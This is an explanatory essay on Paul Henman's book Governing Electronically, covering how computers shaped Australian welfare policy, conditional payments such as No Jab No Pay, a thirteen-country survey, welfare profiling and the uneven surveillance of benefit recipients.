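# Paul Henman's Governing Electronically: how computers change public administration, policy and power

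## What is Governing Electronically about, and how does it approach technology?

In *Governing Electronically* (2010), Paul Henman, an Australian sociologist who has long studied his country's welfare system, examines how governments use computers and how that use changes government itself. He argues that computers affect which policies a government thinks of, whom it watches and what its citizens can expect from it. A common view, by contrast, is that they simply help officials carry out politicians' decisions faster and more cheaply. Henman wrote the book some years before these questions reached a wide public through Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically raised welfare debts from averaged tax-office income data.

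Palgrave Macmillan published the 271-page book on 20 January 2010. Henman divides its twelve chapters into three parts. The first part is theoretical, with an introduction, a chapter on how to think about technology and government, and one on "governmentality", an approach that comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. The second part covers welfare, tax and health in turn. The third part takes up half the chapters and covers changes in government as a whole, including public administration, the speed of decisions, risk, complexity and citizenship. In the abstract of one of these later chapters, *Risk and Targeted Government*, Henman (2010) describes his subject as e-government's contribution to how people perceive social issues, how governments reason about them and what the resulting policies contain.

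Palgrave sells the full text and offers only short chapter abstracts for free, but Henman made many of the same arguments in articles from before and after the book. He states the purpose of chapters 10 and 12 in their abstracts. This section draws the theory of chapters 1 to 3 from the articles, whose wording and examples may differ from the book's.

Henman writes about welfare policy but holds degrees in computer science and mathematics as well as sociology. He also worked in the Australian Public Service, where he asked too many "career-limiting questions", according to *Paul Henman*, a profile by ADM+S, the research centre on automated decision-making to which he now belongs. His University of Queensland staff page, *Professor Paul Henman*, lists a 1996 doctoral thesis on computers, policy and governance in Australia's Department of Social Security.

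Henman (1997) followed this with *Computer Technology*, an article on the same department in which he called computers "political players" in the making of policy. Few others were writing about the subject, and a later survey of four social policy journals, *Digital social policy*, found only one earlier paper on computers in them. Henman then worked on a three-year study with the sociologist Mitchell Dean. Its central question, set out in *E-government* (Henman and Dean, 2002), was whether the new technology and the management reforms around it amounted to new forms of governing.

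### What counts as e-government

Henman dates the word "e-government" to 1999. It was modeled on "e-commerce" and often referred to government websites and the business citizens could do through them. He prefers a much wider meaning that covers any use of electronic information and communication technology in governing, including mainframes, office networks, databases and digital telephone systems.

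His reason is that the web depends on all the rest. When a parent claims a benefit online, the parent sees only the website. An older system behind it may hold the family's record, and another may calculate the payment. A researcher who starts with websites in 1999 misses most of these systems and several decades of their history.

His second complaint is that many official definitions of e-government describe a hope. Henman (2003), in *E-government and the Electronic Transformation of Modes of Rule*, collected several of them. The Australian government's information office promised "seamless, responsive and citizen-focused government". The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined e-government as the use of technology "as a tool to achieve better government". Read strictly, that definition excludes computer systems that make government worse. Henman thought such definitions conflated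 the observation that new technology makes new ways of governing possible with the demand that governments use it to bring about one particular vision.

The vision was also familiar because it closely matched New Public Management, the reforms from the 1980s on that brought business methods, contracts and performance measures into government. Henman noticed that the internet had made these reforms feasible, and that reformers had also come to use it to argue that the reforms had to happen.

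Under the broad definition, much of what looked revolutionary around 2000 had precedents. For example, Centrelink, the Australian agency that delivers social security payments, was developing a system called EDGE for family benefits when Henman studied it. EDGE was an expert system, which is software that applies written rules to the facts of a case. It asked questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers, then worked out what a family could receive and showed the reasons for the result. Staff using it no longer needed to know the legislation in detail. But as Henman pointed out, computers had been making some decisions under the Social Security Act for years before EDGE, and Parliament had already had to amend the Act to give them the authority.

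EDGE did widen the range of places where a claim could be assessed. Because the software held the rules, an office of Medicare, the public health insurer, could in principle assess a family's claim, and eventually a charity or the family itself could too. Henman expected the Medicare version soon and thought an internet version was a long way off. His history therefore includes breaks as well as continuities. In an endorsement printed by the publisher, the political sociologist William Walters credits the book for its insistence that modern government was "machinic long before the advent of computers".

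This definition of e-government is broad enough to include both a tax mainframe and an online petition, which have little in common except that they are electronic. Calling both e-government explains nothing about either, so Henman still has to show what each system changed.

### Governmentality

Foucault introduced the term in lectures at the Collège de France in the 1970s, while tracing a change in how European rulers understood their task. McKee (2009) summarises his account in *Post-Foucauldian Governmentality*, a review of the approach for social policy researchers. In early modern Europe, government stopped being mainly about the ruler's own survival and became concerned with the well-being of the population. Health, sanitation and births became matters for the state.

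Later scholars used "government" more broadly, to mean any calculated attempt to direct how people behave, which Foucault called the "conduct of conduct". In this sense parents and priests govern, as well as parliaments and ministries. Dent (2020) notes that Foucault spoke of the government of children and of souls. People also govern themselves when they diet or keep to a budget.

A study of governmentality examines a rationality, which is a way of reasoning that makes some problems and solutions seem natural, together with the techniques that put it into practice. Suppose a government believes that people are out of work because they do not look hard enough. It requires everyone on unemployment benefit to record ten job applications a fortnight in a diary and bring the diary to the office. The diary turns effort into a number. It gives officials grounds for stopping a payment and claimants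 a reason to monitor their own job search, without forcing anyone to take a job. The diary would make no sense if the government blamed unemployment on a shortage of jobs.

If the diary moved online, a study of efficiency would examine whether the office saves money, and a study of uptake would count how many claimants use the new form. These are reasonable things to study, but both approaches take the diary for granted. Henman asks how a lack of effort came to be the problem, what the office can learn from the electronic version that it couldn't learn from paper, and how it uses that knowledge. In his conference paper *Governmentalities of Gov 2.0*, he takes a similar approach to governments' plans for social media and open data, asking what kind of government they aim for, for what purpose and by what techniques. He contrasts this with the study of political ideology, because governmentality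 gives extra weight to practices.

Henman's focus on the practices of governing allows him to include computers. Followers of Foucault had already written about ledger books, passbooks and paper forms as instruments of rule, and computers fit easily into that list. Henman also argues that such devices not only help governments reach goals they already have, but also make new things calculable and so possible to govern. He had reached this view some years earlier in his study of the Department of Social Security, where he found that computers made parts of social life "knowable and therefore governable".

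### Neutral tools and determinism

The abstract of the last chapter, *Reconfiguring Power, Citizenship, Society* (Henman, 2010), outlines the debate that Henman was joining. Enthusiasts expected computers in government to bring more democracy and a more even spread of power, while others feared that power would gather in fewer hands. Both camps tend to assume that the technology itself will bring about the outcome, a view usually called technological determinism. A third group replied that technology is politically neutral and that people should worry instead about the politicians who use it.

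Henman rejects the view that technology is neutral because tools change what their users can do. He found that computers made previously infeasible policies possible, and the example he later emphasised most was tying family payments to children's immunisation. Designers also build particular ways of working into a system, and those ways can outlast the designers by decades.

Henman is not a technological determinist either. People decide which systems to pay for, ignore some of them and use others in unexpected ways. His example is text messaging, which its developers did not intend as a major means of communication. So neither a technology's hardware nor its designer's intentions determine its effects. Henman argues that people and technology shape each other, with results that depend on the circumstances. Stated this generally, the position is hard to disagree with, and the abstract's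 description of e-government's contribution to power as "complex, multi-layered, contingent and nuanced" also rules out very little.

Henman's position becomes more definite when he turns to databases, whose designers must decide in advance which facts an agency will hold about a person, and in what form. Suppose a welfare agency's screen has fields for income, rent and number of children, but none to show that a claimant has just left a violent home. The caseworker hears about it in the interview and may type it into a notes box, but the agency still cannot easily count such cases. They are missing from the monthly figures, so managers who plan from those figures see no need to hire anyone to deal with them.

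Henman argues that data fields determine what an organisation treats as worth recording, and so what it can know about the people it serves and the basis on which it makes decisions. He adds that the fields reflect what managers want more often than what front-line staff want, which sometimes harms the work.

Neither of the views Henman opposes explains this well. Someone who thought the database was neutral would look for an official who wanted to neglect these claimants, but there may be no such official. A determinist would blame the database, although people chose its fields and could add another. Adding one gets harder over time, as forms, reports and other software come to depend on the existing fields.

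### Ideas, practice and causes

The standing objection to governmentality research is that it describes how authorities think much better than it shows what happens as a result. McKee reports this criticism at length. Many researchers in this tradition work mainly from official documents and tend to "read off" effects from ambitions. For example, a researcher might read in a policy paper that the job diary will teach claimants discipline and conclude that it has, when claimants may be copying out the same list of employers every fortnight and the official may not be reading it. Nikolas Rose, one of the best-known writers in the field, has answered that such work is meant to be "diagnostic rather than descriptive". McKee, who blames Foucault's followers more than Foucault, wants researchers to observe people's daily lives and work as well as read texts.

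McKee was writing about the field in general, and Henman had already done some of what she asks. For his 2003 paper, he interviewed Centrelink's executives, managers, IT professionals and front-office staff and watched the technologies in use, which gave him findings that the official documents would not have. Centrelink had high hopes for Community Connect, a password-protected website that shared its benefit calculators and a directory of services with welfare organisations. In a pilot project, one local Centrelink office and the Smith Family, a charity, tried to improve help for people in financial crisis. Staff from the two organisations met regularly, learned what the others did and changed their own routines. Networked computers played some part, but Henman thought they were probably not necessary for the result, which depended on both sides' willingness to meet.

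That answers the charge of mistaking plans for reality, but it does less to settle the question of cause. In the same paper Henman accepts that nobody can identify a "primary driver" of the move towards government through partnerships and networks. Enthusiasm for networks peaked just as network technology became available, and each probably encouraged the other. He suggests that the internet's main contribution was arguably symbolic, because it helped officials imagine what networked government might look like. That may well be right, but it is hard to think of a test that could prove it wrong.

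Henman's 1997 article makes the bolder claim that the use of computers led to more frequent policy change, less discretion for officials, and more complex and targeted policies. It is hard to tell from the history of a single department how much of this was due to its computers and how much to governments that wanted tighter targeting anyway. A comparison with, for example, a similar department that computerised much later would give more confidence in the claim.

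Henman's method is better suited to the narrower question of whether a given policy could have run without computers. If the government could not have afforded enough clerks to check the records by hand, then the policy depended on computers, whatever the minister's reasons for wanting it.

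## How do computers change the policies that governments adopt?

In *Social Policy and Information Communication Technologies*, Henman describes four ways computers and social policy interact. Governments make policy about technology, for example when they pass privacy laws because agencies hold so many records. They use computers to administer policy, such as by calculating and paying pensions. They also use computers to develop and evaluate policy, by estimating what a new benefit would cost or checking afterwards who received it. Finally, using computers can shape "the very nature and substance" of a policy.

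*Governing Electronically* stands out for arguing that computers affect the content of policies. This claim is more controversial than saying that governments regulate computers and use them to run programmes and do calculations. Henman gives two reasons why researchers had paid it so little attention. They usually treated policymaking and administration as separate activities, and considered computers part of administration. Also, many human services were provided by small voluntary organisations that relied on professional judgement and had little technology to study.

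Policy is not separate from administration when officials choose a rule because they have a computer system that can run it. Henman's main example is an Australian payment to the parents of vaccinated children.

### Vaccination and family payments

Benefits have always had conditions, such as age for a pension or having little money for a means-tested payment. In *Conditional Citizenship*, Henman (2011) uses the term "new conditionality" only when a government makes a benefit in one policy area depend on people's behaviour or circumstances in another. In his example, the Australian Childhood Immunisation Register and the Maternity Immunisation Allowance connect family payments to children's health.

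Australia set up the Australian Childhood Immunisation Register in 1996, after childhood vaccination declined and preventable diseases increased, according to *Australian Immunisation Register*, an operational guide from Services Australia, which now runs the register. The register held the immunisation details of children under seven. The Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the Australian Childhood Immunisation Register* lists measuring national and regional coverage as one of the register's public health functions.

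From 1998 the government also used these records to decide who received the allowance. A doctor or nurse vaccinated a child and reported the child's identity, the vaccine and the date to the register. Software compared these entries with the vaccinations due by the child's age. The result went electronically to Centrelink, which paid a lump sum of around A$200 if the child was up to date or the parent held an approved exemption. In straightforward cases, parents did not have to give Centrelink proof of vaccination, because the health system had already supplied it.

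Later governments made much larger payments depend on the register. *No Jab, No Pay* (2023), a fact sheet for vaccination providers, gives the rules that applied from January 2016. Parents could receive two childcare payments and the year-end supplement to a family benefit only if their children were fully immunised or on a recognised catch-up schedule. The rule covered everyone under 20, and the vaccinations had to be on the register. Medical exemptions remained, but parents could no longer keep the payments by registering a personal objection.

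Under such a rule, a vaccination does not count until someone enters it in the database. This caused trouble for migrant families, according to *No Jab, No Pay — no planning for migrant children*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*. Specialists who prescribed catch-up vaccines usually could not enter them on the register, so a parent could get a child vaccinated, as the policy intended, and still have to find someone with access to record it. Catching up took at least three visits over four months, and four visits over ten months for children aged four to nine.

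### Networks or politics?

Henman claims that electronic networks make such policies workable. He also claims that networks have led policy makers to think of policy areas as linked, so that they look for conditions in one area to attach to payments in another.

The claim about workability is convincing if it is about cost. Clerks could have run the 1998 allowance by checking each child's vaccination card once. Checking every child in the country up to the age of 20, year after year and for several payments, would take more clerks than any government is likely to pay for.

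The claim about thinking is harder to test. The register existed for health reasons two years before the allowance, so an official working on family payments could have seen a ready-made condition in it. But the timing fits a simpler explanation equally well. The register was already part of a national strategy to raise vaccination rates, and offering parents money was an obvious next step. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need interviews with the people who designed the allowance, or their working papers.

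Conditional welfare also has a well-established political explanation, in which governments attached more conditions because they had changed their minds about what citizens owed in return for help. *Creeping conditionality in the UK* links its spread in Britain to the "Third Way" of the Labour government elected in 1997, which held that there should be no rights without responsibilities. That government applied the principle in social security, housing, education and health. *The conditional welfare state* (2022) examines the same government's reforms using the political scientist Peter Hall's distinction between a policy's goals, its instruments and the settings of those instruments.

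Henman replies that the politics matters but is not enough to explain the new conditionality. He wants any account of it to include electronic networks "in addition to political rationalities and realities". Hall's distinction between goals and instruments helps to show what this could mean. A belief in responsibility gives a government a goal, and a register that already covers nearly every young child gives it an instrument. Without the register, a government with the same belief might have issued a leaflet instead, or set a condition that was easier to check.

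That is a good defence of the claim about workability, but it does not support the claim about thinking. Henman's earlier research on partnerships offers some evidence against a strong version of the second claim. The Family Assistance Office, a joint operation of Centrelink, the Health Insurance Commission and the Australian Taxation Office, existed before anyone had a technological plan for it. Henman concluded that a political vision created the partnership and that technology then gave each agency a fuller part in it. He also noted that welfare agencies had exchanged data electronically for some time, often to catch fraud or transfer money, before governments committed themselves to joined-up services. If networks by themselves made officials think in linked terms, governments should have made that commitment sooner. The delay makes more sense if, as Henman suggested, it was the internet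 that helped officials imagine networked government.

In *The place of conditionality and individual responsibility in a "data-driven economy"*, König has since argued that changes in information infrastructure allow governments to extend the conditions they attach to welfare. He adds that the idea of personal responsibility also helps justify how businesses create value from data. So welfare politics may also influence technology.

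### A survey of thirteen countries

Australia's welfare system is unusually centralised and relies heavily on means tests, so its experience may not apply to other countries. Adler and Henman compared Australia's experience with that of twelve other OECD countries in *Computerisation and E-Government in Social Security* (2005).

Adler and Henman sent questionnaires to experts, mostly by e-mail. They looked for two in each country, an insider from the government or a social security institution and an outsider such as an academic. In 2000 they recruited 23 people, who assessed the period from 1985 onwards. A second round in late 2004 had 14 informants from ten countries. The experts in the first round scored each possible consequence of computerisation from +2 (a great increase) to −2 (a great decrease). Where two experts from one country disagreed, the researchers averaged their scores.

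Routine administration scored highest. The production of statistics averaged 1.54, the speed of decisions on new claims 1.42 and the consistency of those decisions 1.31. Staff numbers scored lowest, at −0.65.

These figures are less precise than they look. Each country's score is the opinion of one or two people, some of whom had to guess about benefits or decades they did not know well, and Adler and Henman attach a "health warning" to the figures. Henman was one of the two Australian informants in both rounds, so the Australian answers are not independent support for what he had already concluded about Australia. The other twelve countries are a more useful test.

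### Who decides when software decides?

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis's *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) is the best-known account of how automation affects officials. In a traditional "street-level" agency, an official meets the claimant, reads the file and uses some judgement. In a "screen-level" agency, the official types answers into fixed fields and the software narrows the choice of outcomes. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, the software makes the individual decisions and nobody handles an ordinary case. The paper's examples include Dutch student grants and traffic fines.

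Discretion remains in such an agency because somebody has to turn the law into code. Suppose a benefit rule refers to people who "live together". A caseworker might visit the home or ask about shared meals. A programmer needs a definition that the computer can apply to thousands of cases, such as having the same registered address for three months. The system's designers therefore have more influence over the law than any caseworker had, although most of them never meet a claimant.

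Staff using EDGE, the expert system for family benefits, still interviewed families, but Henman wrote that computers were becoming the decision-makers. The department responsible for family policy wanted EDGE because the rules had become so complex that it worried about the accuracy and consistency of decisions. SoftLaw, a small private company specialising in legal expert systems, helped to build EDGE and tripled in size as a result.

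The survey gives this account some support. Of the six models of fair decision-making that Adler and Henman asked about, the professional one, in which trained staff assess each person's needs, lost most from computerisation. No country reported that claimants had helped design the systems. But informants in eight countries said that computerisation had accompanied more decisions by front-line staff in local offices, and only three disagreed. Denmark and the Netherlands even reported more discretion. Adler and Henman suggest that computers there may have given staff better information instead of deciding for them. The Dutch answer is striking because Bovens and Zouridis also drew their examples from the Netherlands. But those examples, student grants and traffic fines, follow fairly simple rules and may be a poor guide to an office that has to judge whether someone can work.

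### Contracts, targets and what came after

Automation also suited managers. Henman and Dean observed that supporters of New Public Management saw technology as a way to bring performance indicators and market-like arrangements into public services. The reforms often separated the department that wanted a service from the organisation that delivered it. In Australia, for example, the family policy department paid Centrelink, under an agreement, to deliver its benefits. Such a buyer needs to know how many claims the supplier handled, how quickly, and with how many mistakes. Henman argues that contracts and performance measures created a need for electronic information systems, and that these systems made it practical to supervise suppliers, including private ones.

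In ten of the thirteen countries, computerisation coincided with greater use of performance targets and indicators. Informants reported a decrease in Denmark and little change in Sweden and the United States. They also said that the rise of this style of management had other causes, so the survey supports Henman's view that computers contributed to it, but not a stronger claim.

Patrick Dunleavy and colleagues give a different account in *New Public Management Is Dead*, which reduces the reforms to three themes: splitting large departments into smaller units, making suppliers compete and using financial incentives. They argue that by the mid-2000s the reforms had stalled or been reversed in several of the countries that had led them, mainly because they had made government too complicated for citizens to deal with. They expected the replacement to be "digital era governance", in which governments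 would bring scattered functions back together, organise services around people's needs and make digital processes central to their work.

For Henman, computers helped New Public Management to function, while for Dunleavy and colleagues they offered a way out of it. The Family Assistance Office suggests that the two effects can coexist, because it brought three agencies together at one counter while a contract still separated family policymaking from delivery. The accounts also differ in purpose, since a reviewer in *Journal Reviews of Digital Era Governance* (2007) described the book in which Dunleavy and colleagues developed their argument as partly prescriptive. A forecast that is also a recommendation is hard to test, because a government that keeps its contracts and fragmented agencies might be an exception to the trend or might just be ignoring the advice.

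### Faster and more complicated rules

Henman gives one chapter of the book to speed and another to complexity. He had set out part of the argument earlier in *The bane and benefits of computers in Australia's Department of Social Security* (Henman, 1999), an article he wrote while working at the department. He followed two new policies and found that computers had made administration more productive but not more efficient, and that the department had used the extra capacity to extend its administrative practices into new areas. Here too he linked computers to more complex policies, which he attributed to the flexibility of computers.

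A family payment illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the payment falls by 20 cents for every dollar a family earns above a threshold, the threshold rises with each child, and a steeper reduction begins at a higher income. Clerks would have to recalculate the payment whenever a parent's wages changed. An office full of them could do this for a few thousand families but would struggle with a million. Britain's post-war government created its welfare state without computers, and its national insurance paid mostly flat-rate benefits, which clerks could handle with paper files.

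Computers also help governments devise the complications in their policies. To model a new policy, an analyst applies the proposed rules to a sample of households, adds up the cost, and counts the families who would gain or lose. If the minister thinks too many single parents would lose, the analyst can add an exception and rerun the model the same afternoon. Without a model, the minister might not learn about those families until the policy began, and would have less reason to ask for the exception. The 1999 article lists this modelling of future options among the department's six main uses of computers, and describes a culture that increasingly favoured what it could quantify.

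The international evidence gives modest support to the idea that computers make policy more complex. When Adler and Henman asked about the complexity of social security policy, five of the thirteen countries reported a moderate increase, which was the most common answer. Eight reported a moderate increase in the number of benefit types. Seven said computerisation had not helped to simplify policy, though Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said it had. In ten countries the analysis of new proposals had become somewhat deeper, but policy modelling was still among the least computerised functions in 2000.

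Informants in most countries thought that computerisation had saved as much money as predicted between 1985 and 2000. In most countries some of the savings went into a wider range of administrative tasks, as Henman had found in his department, though Australia was, oddly, one of four exceptions. Almost no governments used the savings to raise benefits. For 2000 to 2004, only France, of eight countries, clearly reported achieving the predicted savings.

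The survey's findings on speed are the hardest to reconcile with a simple version of the argument that computers change policy. Computers clearly made it quicker to update benefit rates (a score of 1.35), and a government that can recalculate every payment overnight can also change the rules more often. Informants in both Australia and Finland said that computerisation had greatly increased their governments' ability to introduce new policies, but policy then changed much more often in Australia and less often in Finland.

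Even flexible computer systems can also slow policy changes as they age. Informants in the Netherlands and Britain thought that computerisation had made it harder to introduce new policy, and Adler and Henman suspect that ageing software was the cause. In nine of the thirteen countries, computing considerations limited when governments could change policy. Britain had delays with its Christmas bonus and cold weather payments, and Norway with pension credits for people who cared for disabled relatives.

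### Do different welfare states use computers differently?

If computers pushed every government in the same direction, they should have similar effects in very different welfare states. Adler and Henman grouped the countries they studied by a standard classification. Five were "liberal" states (Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland and the United States), where means tests and markets play a large part. Four were Scandinavian "social democratic" states with broad public provision, and four were "conservative" continental states that rely on social insurance.

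Some differences followed these lines. The English-speaking countries were generally the keenest on new technology and the Scandinavian ones the least keen. Four of the five liberal states reported that computers had de-skilled their staff, while Finland and the Netherlands reported the opposite. Adler and Henman link this to the strength of trade unions and different approaches to industrial relations. Three of the four conservative states put managing complexity among their top three aims for 1985 to 2000, compared with two of the five liberal states and none of the Scandinavian ones.

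Other results cut across the groups. Reducing costs was a top-three aim in two liberal states, two conservative ones and one Scandinavian one. Most countries reported that computerisation had increased means-testing, but Denmark, Norway and the United States reported no change, although the United States has little else in common with the other two in this field. Adler and Henman take this to suggest that computers make a state more able to means-test, but that politicians decide whether to use that ability. They conclude that technology, welfare traditions and national circumstances all had some influence. The survey cannot show how much each factor mattered, because it covered only four or five countries in a group and had no more than two opinions from each country.

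They also compared what each country had wanted from its computers with what its informants said it got. The two bore some resemblance across the thirteen countries as a whole, but matched rather poorly within individual countries. This counts against the view that computers are neutral tools that carry out a government's wishes, though the mismatch could also come from badly managed IT projects or from governments whose stated aims were not their real ones.

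## What does the book say about surveillance, citizenship and state power?

An agency that keeps records on millions of people can use them to sort people as well as pay them. In his chapter on risk and targeted government, Henman argues that computers helped spread both the habit of treating social problems as risks and the practice of targeting, in which a government divides a population into segments and gives each a different level of service, obligation or scrutiny. His abstract shows how common the language of risk had become by 2010, with examples from warnings about smoking, advice on buying shares and the argument for locking up asylum seekers as a threat to social cohesion.

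Henman's earlier article, *Targeted! Population segmentation, electronic surveillance and governing the unemployed in Australia* (2004), gives more detail. It examines the control of benefit overpayments and fraud, the distribution of employment services, and workfare, which requires people to work or do some other activity in return for benefits.

### From records to risk groups

An agency can segment a population with little more than a database. If it already holds each claimant's age, address and time on benefit, it can list, say, everyone under 25 who has been out of work for six months. That segment becomes a risk group when an analyst finds that an unusually large share of similar people were overpaid or stayed unemployed, and assumes the same will happen to the current members. The agency then decides whether the group should get extra checks, help or duties.

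In an early survey of profiling, Clarke (1993) defined it as a way to generate "suspects or prospects" from a large population. He distinguished it from data matching, which compares different agencies' records to find discrepancies. Matching might show that a woman told the tax office about a job she had not mentioned to the welfare office. Profiling can single out someone whose records contain no discrepancy.

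Australia's Department of Social Security began selecting people for review by risk in the mid-1980s. Henman and Greg Marston, a colleague at the University of Queensland, quote the department's 1987 annual report in *The Social Division of Welfare Surveillance* (2008). The department explained in the report that detailed reviews of every client would waste resources because most clients were honest. Analysts used statistical surveys to work out which kinds of people had an above-average risk of incorrect payment. A computer then picked out clients with those characteristics, and regional staff reviewed them. The department recorded the results to improve the selection.

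Employment services used a similar calculation to decide how much help to give each unemployed person. The Job Seeker Classification Instrument, introduced in 1998, estimated the person's risk of long-term unemployment.

Henman found that governments justified targeting in these cases by appealing to risk, moral obligation or welfare dependency. These are separate arguments. For example, a rule might send young people to a work programme after six months on benefit. One minister might defend it by saying that this group is likely to stay unemployed, a prediction that figures could refute. Another might say that people owe the community something in return for their benefit, a moral claim that doesn't depend on those figures. A third might say that living on benefit makes people less able or willing to work, a causal claim that needs its own evidence.

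Henman thinks information technology was particularly important in enabling governments to think about population segments and act on them. This is convincing for risk, because nobody can calculate the odds for hundreds of small groups without a computer. It is less convincing for obligation, because a minister can believe in obligations, such as the conditions on family payments, without a database.

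### Is it fair to judge people by their group?

Henman discussed the ethics of profiling in a 2005 article for the *Journal of E-Government*. According to Nextgov's *Is a targeted Web site a good thing?* (2006), he predicted in that article that governments would drift towards customised services for definable groups. He told Nextgov that targeting is often more efficient but "goes against the grain of equal treatment". In *Digital social policy*, which cites the 2005 article, he describes the problem as treating people differently because of "possibilities or calculated futures, not actualities".

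When an agency investigates people because they fit a profile, they have done nothing to prompt the investigation, which is in tension with the presumption of innocence. But Taylor (2018), in *On the presumption of innocence in data-driven government*, argues that the principle is of limited use against unfair profiling, which has become complex and often works indirectly by sorting people into groups. A criminal court presumes that a defendant did not do what the prosecutor alleges, but an agency makes no allegation when it places a claimant in a high-risk group.

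There is still a good case for targeting. Reviews cost money, and they are a nuisance for people whose payments are correct. An agency that cannot check everyone has to choose whom to check, and choosing by hunch may involve more prejudice than using a profile. *Digital social policy* also says that differentiated policies respond better to human diversity than a single rule for everyone. *The opportunities and barriers of user profiling in the public sector* (2005) argues for profiling on efficiency grounds, saying it can improve communication with citizens, but lists trust, control and privacy among the obstacles.

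An invented example helps test both sides. Suppose an agency pays benefits to 100,000 people, overpays 4,000 of them, and has enough staff to review 10,000 people a year. Reviewing people at random would find about 400 overpayments and needlessly trouble about 9,600 people. Suppose also that 10,000 of the claimants do casual work with changing hours, and that 12% of them are overpaid. Reviewing only this group would find 1,200 overpayments, three times as many, and trouble 800 fewer people whose payments are correct.

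That is a large gain, but the burden falls on the same people every year. Under random selection, a claimant can expect a review about once in ten years. The profile selects a casual worker every year, even if their payments are always correct, and never selects someone with regular hours. The agency also misses the 2,800 overpayments outside the group. After a few years, its review files contain overpayments only to casual workers, which makes the profile look better than it is.

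The agency could correct part of this by using 1,000 of its reviews on a random sample of everyone else. It could then check whether the profile still held, and would find only about 90 fewer overpayments. The Department of Social Security's statistical surveys may have served the same purpose, provided they covered all kinds of clients. Clarke warned of another distortion that reviews alone would not reveal. Organisations hold more data about poorer people, who apply for benefits more often, so the data behind a profile can be skewed from the start.

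Targeting is easier to defend when the group receives help. Suppose the 4,000 are people who would otherwise still be unemployed in a year, and the agency has 10,000 training places to offer instead of 10,000 reviews. The profile again reaches three times as many of the people who need it. Someone selected by mistake now attends an unnecessary course, which is easier to bear than an investigation as long as the course is voluntary. The 2,800 people outside the group who needed training and got none have the strongest complaint.

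Henman proposed limiting which characteristics a profile may use. He told Nextgov that agencies should choose characteristics fundamental to the situation, and not use race or age simply because they are prominent in society or already in the files. Casual hours would pass this test because changing wages make incorrect payments more likely, but country of birth would fail even if it predicted overpayments just as well. He also wanted independent, public checks on whether a profile was necessary. Profiling would still be unfair to casual workers whose payments are always correct, but an agency that knows why errors happen could make hours easier to report, and so have less need to investigate anyone.

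### Whom does the state watch?

Henman and Marston examined how a whole society distributes scrutiny, as well as whether a single profile is fair. They drew on Richard Titmuss, a British social policy scholar who argued in 1955 that welfare includes not only state benefits and services but also tax allowances ("fiscal welfare") and benefits from employers, such as sick pay ("occupational welfare"). These also support people's well-being, though the public rarely thinks of them as welfare. Henman and Marston's "social division of welfare surveillance" is the idea that the level of scrutiny people face depends on which kind of welfare they receive.

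Their best example is Family Tax Benefit Part A, a payment to all but high-income families. A parent who claimed it through Centrelink had to complete a 32-page form and prove that the child existed, with a birth certificate or a sticker from the hospital. A parent who claimed it through a tax return ticked a box and supplied no proof. Paying the benefit every fortnight, before the family's annual income is known, might justify checking incomes more carefully, but it would not explain why only one of these parents had to prove that the child existed.

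The overall figures are harder to interpret. In 2004–05, Centrelink carried out 3.8 million reviews and raised debts of A$390.6 million from 392,116 people, an average of A$996 each. The Australian Taxation Office had many more clients but carried out fewer than 2 million reviews, which led to debts of more than A$5.1 billion. Prosecutors nevertheless took many more social security cases than tax cases to court. According to 2006 budget papers, a taskforce pursuing tax avoiders returned A$7.53 for every dollar spent, compared with A$1.94 for compliance work on social security.

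Henman and Marston conclude that the motive for watching welfare recipients so closely was moral rather than economic. The comparison with tax enforcement is imperfect, because many benefits depend on circumstances that change during the year, and a taskforce on tax avoidance probably started with the cases that brought in the most money. But a government that mainly wanted to recover public money would have had good reason to move some of its investigators to the Tax Office.

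They found similar differences in housing. Homeowners received tax exemptions and first-home grants that were not means-tested. Public tenants had to report their income regularly and accept inspections, checks on how many people lived with them and, on larger estates, security cameras. Senior executives whose employers housed them faced little or no scrutiny. Among benefit recipients, age pensioners had an easier time than disability pensioners, who had an easier time than the unemployed.

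Private tenants could also end up in databases that estate agents used to screen applicants. A company called TICA listed people for unpaid rent, but also for unkempt gardens and unauthorised pets. A listing lasted three years, or could last indefinitely if money was involved.

This example helps to explain why Henman and Marston consider privacy too narrow a frame. Privacy rules may let a tenant correct a false entry, if the tenant knows it exists. They do not help a tenant whose garden really was unkempt, and they do not address whether landlords should have this much power when affordable housing is scarce. Henman and Marston also object that privacy frames surveillance as a problem for individuals, when its burdens fall mostly on particular groups.

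Henman and Marston argue instead that people who receive support for the same purpose should face similar scrutiny. A government could meet that standard by giving every parent the 32-page form. To object, Henman and Marston would need a view of how much scrutiny is reasonable for anyone, and privacy is one of the few established ways to argue about that.

The comparison with the Tax Office also suggests a limit to what computers explain. The Tax Office used an automated risk assessment to find unusual claims in returns, and otherwise largely trusted what taxpayers wrote. Both agencies therefore used automated selection by risk, but one treated people with suspicion and the other with trust. Henman and Marston acknowledge that close surveillance of the poor is much older than computers, but they think digital records concentrate the authorities' capacity to monitor people and enforce the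 rules.

### Three dimensions of power

A few years after the book, Henman developed its closing argument on power and wrote that e-government increases both the power of the state and the freedom of citizens. Both can increase if power is not a fixed quantity that one side gains when the other loses. For example, an online benefits system lets a parent make a claim at midnight and also gives the agency a fuller record of the family. Many people supply such information willingly because they get something in return. Henman also notes in *Digital social policy* that coding the rules into software has made citizens' entitlements clearer.

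Henman divides the power of e-government into three dimensions. The technical dimension is what the devices can do and how their design influences the way people use them. The discursive dimension is how people talk about e-government and what they imagine it could become. The human dimension is what politicians, managers, companies and citizens do with the technology, including refusing to use it.

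Computer networks made it technically possible for citizens to help write policy online or even vote on individual laws. Governments and enthusiasts described a future of open, collaborative government. But elected politicians did not want to give up control over policy, and most citizens had little time or desire to take part in consultations. Britain's coalition government asked the public for ideas online in 2010 but changed little policy as a result. Henman observes that governments adopted interactive tools more readily for delivering services, which was politically safer.

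This is a sensible account of what went wrong, but the three dimensions work better as a list of things to examine than as a theory, because one cannot use them to predict which will prevail. In online democracy, politicians' interests and public indifference explain most of the outcome.

Andrew Power's *Governance, Social Media and The Cybercitizen* (2013) uses the same framework to reach a more hopeful conclusion. He accepts Henman's argument that computers encouraged governments to see their work in terms of quantities, but expects social media to encourage a more qualitative approach and empower citizens. The British consultation suggests that neither result is automatic, since ministers can invite comments and then ignore them.

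### What happens to social citizenship?

Social citizenship means the social rights, such as income support, that people hold as members of a political community. In his article on the immunisation payments, Henman concludes that electronic networks and politics are together making social citizenship "more conditional, segmented, individualized and unequal".

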